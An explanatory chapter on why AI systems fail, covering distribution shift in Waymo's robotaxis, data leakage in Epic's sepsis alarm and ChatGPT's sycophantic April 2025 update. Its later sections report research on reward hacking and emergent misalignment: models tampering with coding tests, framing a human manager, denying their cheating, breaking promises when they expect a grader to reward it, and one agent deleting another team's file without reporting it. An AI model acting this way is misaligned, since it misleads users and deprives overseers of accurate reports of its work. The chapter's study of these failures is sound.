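In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each outcome look the same as before. For example, a recession might double every borrower's odds of default, while the people who default have much the same records as earlier defaulters. This is the easiest shift to correct if the developers recognise it. The score s in the loan model is the logarithm of the odds of default, so they can add log 2, about 0.69, to the parameter b and leave the weights unchanged.

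Real events usually mix the three, and even a slight shift can greatly reduce accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They ran a wide range of existing image classifiers on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although they had not blurred the pictures or added artificial snow, as researchers did in other robustness tests of that period. The drop depended heavily on how they picked the photographs, and it disappeared when they kept only those that human labellers had agreed on most readily.

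Those classifiers are old, and the size of the drop isn't evidence about the best current models or about robotaxis. The experiment is still useful because it isolates the effect of the data. The models and the task stayed the same, and both test sets came from the same sort of source. The models still scored clearly differently on two collections of photographs that a person would struggle to tell apart.

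### Two ways to watch for drift

An organisation that already uses a model can watch for such changes in two ways. The more direct way is to label a sample of recent inputs with the right answers and measure the model's accuracy again. This detects any shift that affects accuracy, if the sample is large enough. With 1,000 labelled inputs, a rise in the error rate from 0.14 to 8.1 percent would be obvious, because the expected number of errors would go from one or two to about 81. A rise from 0.14 to 0.28 percent would probably go unnoticed.

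It can be hard to find out whether an AI system's decision was right. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. With Waymo's stops, the right answer is not obvious even afterwards. The company told the California Public Utilities Commission that only an expert reviewing each stop by hand could determine whether the car had really needed help.

The other way is to compare recent inputs with the training data. A bank could check each month whether applicants' incomes, debts and ages are spread as they were in its old records. The bank doesn't need to know whether the applicants repaid their loans, so the check can raise an alarm the same day. Waymo's new alert is similar, although it counts requests from cars rather than comparing data with a training set. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals is a sign that the cars are meeting unusual conditions, even if no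 one has judged their driving.

But comparing inputs can only reveal changes in P(x). Suppose half of a bank's applicants have low debts and half have high debts. The model has correctly learned from old records that 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second defaulted. Then interest rates rise, and the default rate in the high-debt group goes to 30 percent. The applicants are still split evenly, so the comparison shows no difference. The model still predicts an average default rate of 6 percent, while the true rate is now 16 percent.

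More data or a better statistical test would not help, because the inputs are the same as before. Monitoring the model's predictions would not help either, since the model computes them from the inputs. The change can be detected only from outcomes. The comparison may also raise a false alarm, for instance when the bank opens a branch in a town with younger customers whose repayments the model predicts as well as anyone else's.

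Most organisations would benefit from using both methods, comparing inputs to get an early warning and using labelled samples to check accuracy. When the true outcome takes years to arrive, they can use early signs such as a missed first payment instead, but this carries the same risk as the loan model's first-year measure.

### Is fragility just poor development noticed later?

One could argue that every fragile system is a badly developed one whose faults have not yet come to light. San Francisco's agencies come close to saying this about Waymo. They argue that everyone knows power cuts and earthquakes will happen, even if a company calls them "edge cases" or "novel challenges", so regulators should make companies plan for them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's failure during the blackout was one of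 operational management, not of the software in the cars.

Much in the record supports this view. Waymo knew about dark traffic signals and had designed its cars to handle them. It also knew the size of its fleet and its staff, so it could have worked out the effect of a city-wide outage in advance. It had also had a warning on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to its hotline during an emergency, 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

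The usual reply is that no test set contains every future condition. Developers can test for each condition they think of, but conditions also combine, so the list has no end. Events in the year after the blackout give this reply some support. In July 2026 the mayor asked the state for new standards after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November the company paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, a problem that telling the fleet about a blackout would not solve (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

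However, the reply is only a partial excuse. Also in November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the company had already taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), Waymo notes that the construction zone incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it restricted its own freeway driving in other markets while it reviewed its performance. Construction zones are a normal part of driving, and after May the company knew that its cars had trouble with them, so the incident looks more like poor development than fragility.

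The trouble during the blackout seems to have been part fragility and part poor planning. Some cars hesitated at dark signals, which was fragility in the strict sense, though fairly mild given how many signals the fleet crossed. The shortage of help for those cars was a planning fault that a competent team could have found with the kind of arithmetic used above. That shortage turned a number of hesitant cars into a city-wide nuisance.

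The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better tests deal with the conditions that developers can foresee. For the rest, a company needs a fallback that works even when nobody has identified the cause. Waymo could, for example, stop accepting new rides in a district when requests for help approach the number its staff can answer, whether the reason is a power cut, a flood or a parade. It would have to do this well before the staff were overwhelmed, because cars already carrying passengers would still need help to finish their trips. It would also lose some rides on evenings when the surge turned out to be harmless. After the blackout, Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported a call for regulators to require proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Waymo can't realistically rehearse an earthquake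 on the streets, but it can send its own help desk a surge of simulated requests and see how many cars end up waiting.

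## Poor development: a hospital sepsis alarm and a withdrawn ChatGPT update

The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm used at hundreds of American hospitals, performed poorly on ordinary days, unlike Waymo's cars, which got into trouble on an unusual one. Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that causes organs to begin failing. About a third of the people who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague, and doctors miss many cases. Epic Systems' chief executive says the company supplies the medical record software for 54 percent of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), so an alarm built into those records could reach many wards.

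Epic released the model in 2018. It has much the same form as the loan model. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Epic developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

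Three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals, in 2,552 of which patients developed sepsis. The model's area under the curve, a standard measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. The alarm went off in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

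### What the measures mean on a ward

Pick one stay with sepsis and one without, both at random. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the stay with sepsis has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀),

where s₁ is the score of the stay with sepsis and s₀ the score of the other. A perfect model gets 1.0 and a coin toss gets 0.5, so 0.63 is closer to the coin. The measure takes its name from a graph that plots the share of cases caught against the share of false alarms at every possible threshold.

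A hospital has to pick one threshold, and then two other measures matter. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off the alarm. Specificity is the share of stays without sepsis in which the alarm stays silent. Michigan's hospitals used a threshold of 6, at which sensitivity was 33 percent and specificity 83 percent, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. For 10,000 stays, 660 of them with sepsis, those rates give the following counts:

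| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 218 | 1,588 | 1,806 |
| No alarm | 442 | 7,752 | 8,194 |
| Total | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,806 alarms, 218 are right, or about 12 percent, a share called the positive predictive value. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 119 cases, so the model does better than chance. The table also shows why overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a model. The model is right in 7,970 of the 10,000 stays, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 9,340.

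Some of the false alarms occur because sepsis is rare. A much better model, with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, would catch 528 cases and still raise 934 false alarms, so only 36 percent of its alarms would be correct. The low positive predictive value is therefore weaker evidence against Epic's model than the AUC, which does not depend on how common sepsis is.

False alarms still take up staff time. One clinician told MedCity News (2021) about a patient with a lung disease whose breathlessness and rapid heart rate seemed to set off the alarm two or three times a day. Each time, the nurses wondered whether they were failing the patient.

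### Labels, treatment orders and data leakage

To train the model, Epic had to label which past patients had sepsis and when it began. It used billing codes to identify the cases. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are a poor guide to who was ill. Epic set the start of each case at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Singh as saying "they developed the model to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians". Cases that doctors overlooked, which an alarm ought to find, might never have counted as sepsis in training.

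Epic also gave the model information about treatment, including antibiotic orders. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order is a good sign that a patient may have sepsis, but also that the doctor has already thought of it.

Suppose a program's only input is whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics, and doctors have ordered them for 80 percent of patients with sepsis and 20 percent of the others. The program then ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two tie with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which would look respectable in a sales document. But before doctors order any antibiotics, every patient has the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

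A second Michigan group looked for this effect in the real model. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated the AUC for 77,582 hospital stays three times, each time with fewer of the scores. It was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, including those from after sepsis had set in, and 0.62 with only the scores from before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. When they also removed every score that came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (another blood test for suspected sepsis), the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. About 5 percent of the alarms were then right, the same as the share of all stays with sepsis.

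The treatment inputs explain only part of the fall. Early in a stay, there is less on record about a patient, so any model would do worse. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, as one would expect if Epic's relied on doctors' suspicions. But the comparison also suggests that sepsis is very hard for any model to predict before anyone suspects it.

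This fault is called data leakage. Information that the model won't have in use gets into its training or its test, so the test result looks better than the performance users will see. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* likens leakage to giving away the answers before an exam. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, sort it into three broad groups. Developers may fail to keep the test data apart from the training data. They may use an input that stands in for the answer, as the antibiotic order does. Or they may test on data that differs from the cases they make claims about. Epic's choice is a subtle example, because the order is in the patient's record when the model reads it, but an alarm based on it comes too late to help the doctor who wrote the order.

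Leakage is common even among researchers who publish their methods. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their latest tally, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. One review of legal research found leakage or related faults in 156 of 171 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected the errors in four political science papers that had reported great success in predicting civil wars with complex models. After the corrections, those models did little better than the decades-old method they were supposed to replace. The total depends on which fields have been checked, and AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that it is a vast underestimate.

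### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 study. It said the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said a higher threshold would have suited ordinary doctors and nurses better. It also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying its customers could look up the formula and the accuracy figures.

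The point about the threshold is weak. Epic itself recommended a value between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed more. The AUC of 0.63 covers every threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it.

Epic had a better argument in the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged before they had received timely antibiotics. The company said the alarm would probably have identified these patients when doctors might have missed them. Wong, Otles and colleagues cite the same number as a sign of weakness, because it is only 7 percent of the sepsis cases. There was one such patient for every 38 stays with an alarm. Whether the alarm is worth the trouble depends on how quickly a nurse can dismiss the other 37, and on whether the staff still pay attention to alarms after dismissing so many.

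Singh also conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Results from later studies of the first version varied widely, partly because patients and practices differ between hospitals, which is a form of distribution shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, well below Epic's figures. Epic replied that the review dealt largely with its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

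By then, Epic had replaced the model, at least for new users. The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic made changes that closely match the main criticisms. It adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients. It also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

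They seem to have worked. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers excluded all scores recorded after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

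False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of alarms were right. The lowest figure came from Michigan, where the 2021 study had found 12 percent. The new version raises about as many false alarms there per true alarm, but it catches 60 percent of cases instead of 33. However, the two studies defined sepsis differently. The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out 10 to 30 percent of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

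A test at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, gave more mixed results on how early the new version works. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. The AUC held up when they excluded scores from after a blood culture or antibiotic order, but fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate test. This is far better than 0.47, but suggests that some of the model's apparent skill still depends on what doctors have already done.

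Epic said that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI took only days to withdraw its faulty product. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The release finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the assistant flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* explains this behaviour, usually called sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions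 that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Simon Willison called that explanation relatively thin. The second came out on May 2 and described how the company trains, tests and releases updates. Willison compared it to a good engineering report after an outage.

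In the later stages of OpenAI's training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The model had in effect learned the wrong goal, so the case is also partly one of incorrect learning.

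Before the release, the update went through four kinds of check.

- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations look mainly for help that the model might give to a malicious user, and also cover high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A failure here can stop a release. OpenAI also measured some other faults, such as deception, but mostly to track progress.
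- In spot checks, which the company calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model at length. Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about the change in tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. Those who tried the update seemed to like it.

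None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The managers weighed good results against the vague unease of a few testers and released the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was less independent than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well. Epic's evaluation had a similar defect, because doctors' actions influenced both what the model learned and which answers were counted as correct. In both cases, a larger test of the same kind would have made the developers more confident without fixing the problem.

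OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks, invite some users to try updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. These were plans made a week after the release, so they provide little evidence of how well the later process worked.

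### Would ordinary good practice have caught the fault?

Failure alone doesn't show that a system was poorly developed, because every failed system looks badly developed once someone has found the fault. A reasonable test is whether ordinary good practice, as competent developers understood it at the time, was affordable and would likely have revealed that particular fault before release.

OpenAI does badly on both. The Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Checking a product against its specification is standard engineering practice, and the company already ran such checks for other parts of the document. A simple test would have been to give the old and new versions a few hundred bad plans and count how often each version praised them. Since users noticed the change within a weekend, such a test would very probably have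 found it.

Epic's case is less clear, because its choice of label has some defence. Epic says that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it built the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The definition appeared in 2016, two years before the release, though Epic may have settled on its training data earlier. Experts still disagree about what counts as sepsis, so any choice would have drawn criticism. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and got 5,832 cases with one, 3,881 with another and 2,366 with the third.

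The treatment inputs are harder to excuse. Data leakage was a familiar problem, and the usual precaution is to ask what the user will know when the model makes its prediction. The doctors this alarm was meant to alert earlier would plainly know their own orders. But Kamran and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had previously measured how well sepsis models predict before treatment begins. It is hard to call a precaution ordinary practice when a whole field neglected it, however obvious it seems afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan don't regard such errors as a sign of carelessness, and Narayanan has made several himself.

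A simpler precaution would have been for outsiders to test the model at more hospitals before hundreds of them came to rely on it. Such testing was well-known practice in medicine, and the 2021 study shows that hospital records were enough for it. The hospitals share the responsibility, since they commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues point out. On balance, the first version seems to qualify as poor development, more because of how Epic and its customers tested it than how Epic designed it.

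Hindsight distorts these judgements because people tend to remember the warnings that proved right and forget the ones that came to nothing. Suppose OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about 25 of every 100 updates, including all 5 that were faulty. An update that made them uneasy would then have a 20 percent chance of being faulty, not much higher than the chance that a sepsis alarm is right. Releasing it anyway could be reasonable or reckless, depending on how much harm a delay would cause. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had raised concerns about earlier updates, so outsiders can't tell how strong this warning was.

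OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy before April 2025 but no test for it. The missing test is better evidence of poor development than the testers' unease, because it can be judged without hindsight. Developers can make later judgements fairer by recording before each release which faults they looked for and what result would have stopped the release. For a sepsis alarm, the record might include the AUC before the first treatment order and the minimum the model must reach. A hospital could then ask for that AUC before buying the alarm.

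## Incorrect learning: coding models that learn to pass tests without solving the task

Developers train coding models largely by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method by which ChatGPT learned to flatter its users in April 2025. A coding model's score comes from an automatic test of each program it writes. Flattery can't affect this score as it can a user's thumbs-up, but a model may find a way to pass the test without solving the task. For example, some testing scripts run the submitted program first and check its answers afterwards. A program meant to sort a list can pass without sorting anything if it shuts down the whole process before the check, with the code that signals success.

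Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task. In November 2025, a team of 21, including people from Anthropic and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat, CyberScoop reported in *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*. The study is titled *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, where "production RL" refers to the reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses to build its Claude models.

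### What Anthropic's model learned

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) started with a language model that had not yet been trained as an assistant and told it about ways to cheat on coding tests. They did this either by mentioning the tricks in the instructions for each task or by training the model on invented articles and blog posts that described them. They then trained the model on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The hints help the model learn to cheat sooner, because training can only reinforce what a model tries.

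The model learned to cheat, as the team expected, but they didn't expect the habit to spread beyond coding. In tests unrelated to its coding tasks, the model reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with people who had bad intentions and framed colleagues, though nobody had trained it to deceive. It also sometimes acted against the people and tools meant to oversee it. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when a model trained on a narrow task develops broad misconduct like this.

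Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because Anthropic's training tasks and Claude's parameters are not public. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce it with four models whose parameters anyone can download. All four learned to cheat when the instructions described the tricks, even with a request not to use them. The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. One of the smallest models framed the manager in 65 percent of runs, but it averaged 12.8 percent across all six misconduct tests. The largest model's wider behavior hardly changed when it learned to cheat from instructions.

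Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Meta's Llama 3.3, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt, and their misconduct in other tests rose as they cheated more. Misconduct did not rise in runs where the model never learned that cheating was rewarded. Cheating therefore seems to spread to other misconduct, but how far depends on the model and the details of training.

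### When a shortcut pays

Suppose that honest work on a coding task passes the test 60 percent of the time and a shortcut passes 95 percent of the time. A pass earns one point. The developers also run a detector that catches a shortcut with probability d, and a caught shortcut earns nothing and loses a point. On average the shortcut still pays if

0.95(1 − d) − d > 0.60,

which means d < 0.35 / 1.95, or about 18 percent. Developers who catch one shortcut in ten are still training their model to cheat.

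The threshold is higher for harder tasks. If honest work passes only 10 percent of the time, the shortcut earns a higher average score until the detector catches about 44 percent of cases. Developers need hard tasks to improve a model, and those are the tasks on which cheating has the largest advantage. Raising the penalty to five points lowers the 18 percent threshold to about 6 percent. But detectors also make mistakes. If this one wrongly flags 5 percent of honest work, the average honest score falls to 0.95 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.32, and the developers have to catch about 11 percent of shortcuts instead of 6.

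Training can teach a model to cheat without the model reasoning that it should. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training strengthens whatever the attempts with above-average scores had in common. When every honest attempt fails and one shortcut passes the tests, training reinforces only the shortcut. A cheating detector changes this only for the shortcuts it recognises. Others still earn points, so training may replace crude cheating with cheating that the detector misses.

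### Closing loopholes and permitting cheating

The obvious remedy is to close the loopholes. When Jose and Stastny trained Llama on a repaired version of their tasks, it showed less misconduct than the models that had learned to cheat. But developers rarely find every loophole, so Anthropic also tested remedies for models that have already started to cheat.

Ordinary safety training, in which people rate a model's answers, was only partly successful. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work. Someone who judged the model by chatting with it could therefore miss the problem.

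Inoculation prompting, which means changing the instructions during training to say that cheating is allowed, worked better. The model went on cheating, but its misconduct elsewhere fell sharply. Strict warnings against cheating had the opposite effect. This is probably because a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns that breaking rules is rewarded, whereas a model with permission to cheat is following instructions and learns less that would carry over to misconduct in other settings. Anthropic says it uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating that it fails to notice.

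The outside evidence for this remedy is mixed. Jose and Stastny found that models trained with permission to cheat scored about as well on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat, but they also report that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny then tried giving permission in advance, by training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. Afterwards, the model spoke favourably of cheating and defended that view in debate. A model's stated views are evidently a poor guide to what it will learn next, since this one, when it later learned to cheat, became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

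Permission may also make the cheating depend on the wording of the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that cheated almost every time when their instructions included a permissive sentence, and almost never after the researchers removed it. This helps if the sentence is never used again, but a user could write something similar by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave misconduct that appears only when such triggers are present.

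### Shortcut features, rewarded proxies and misplaced goals

Reward hacking is one of at least three forms of incorrect learning, and they need different repairs.

A shortcut feature is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gave a well-known example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1 percent of the NIH images. Ranking patients only by hospital would have reached an AUC of 0.861, better than many real diagnostic models. The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

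The researchers trained a second network to identify where an image came from, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. This showed that the clue was available, but not that a pneumonia model would use it. To test that, they built training sets that differed in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the model did about as well on the Indiana images as on test images from the training hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one of them, the model's score rose on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the model was using the hospital as a clue.

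When training rewards a proxy, the fault is in the score. A coding test is a proxy for working software, just as first-year payments were a proxy for full repayment in the loan model. Training pushes the model towards whatever raises the score, so developers have to fix the score. Collecting more varied data won't help if they grade all of it with the same faulty score.

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when every score it receives is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned ten points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of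 the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical scores on every training level, and the agent had apparently learned the simpler goal of going right.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had not established whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, and a developer might not notice the ambiguity.

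### How often current models cheat

Since December 1, 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has published cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the average over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. The figures for some of the models are:

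| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest cheating rates. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, and they suggest that cheating on this scale is avoidable. The gap between 0.8 and 1.1 percent means little. An average can also hide a fault that occurs mainly in one situation, as it did with Waymo's cars. A model that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would have an average of 0.8 percent.

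Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This is bad work, but it may have a different cause from a program switching off its own test. The tracker records behaviour, so it can't show what training taught the model.

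The rates also do not carry over directly to other settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when they had no one to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. A company that runs agents in teams could therefore see much more cheating than it would expect from testing single agents.

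Evaluators may also miss some cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses them. NIST cautions that its own counts of cheating include only what its search tool found and may leave cases out. Asking models whether they cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

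A harder problem arises if a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, because a model can cheat out of habit without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave perfectly well. The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's older model o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other said the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

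A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* gives figures of 40 and 24 percent for an earlier version, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Such a model would do well on a test of honesty as long as it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A low cheating rate on a test is therefore better evidence of how a model behaves in similar situations than of how it behaves when no grader seems to be present.

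### Losing ability and pursuing the wrong thing

Fragility and the CoinRun agent's failure both appear when conditions change. Langosco and colleagues tell them apart by asking whether the agent kept its skill. An agent that falls into a pit or gets stuck on a new level has lost its skill, while one that clears every obstacle and runs past the coin still has it but uses it for the wrong goal.

They define this formally, with τ as the path an agent takes in the new conditions. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path for an agent pursuing some goal, and p_dev(τ) is its probability for a device that follows a routine without any goal. The agent has learned the wrong goal if it earns little reward and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

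The same reasoning can suggest which goal it has learned. Suppose an agent seeking coins would run past an easy one in 5 percent of levels, and an agent heading for the right-hand end would do so in 80 percent. Each coin the agent passes multiplies the odds in favour of the second explanation by 16, so after three the odds are about 4,000 to 1. This method can only compare goals that someone has thought of. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level, and the researchers had to run further experiments to show that this was unlikely.

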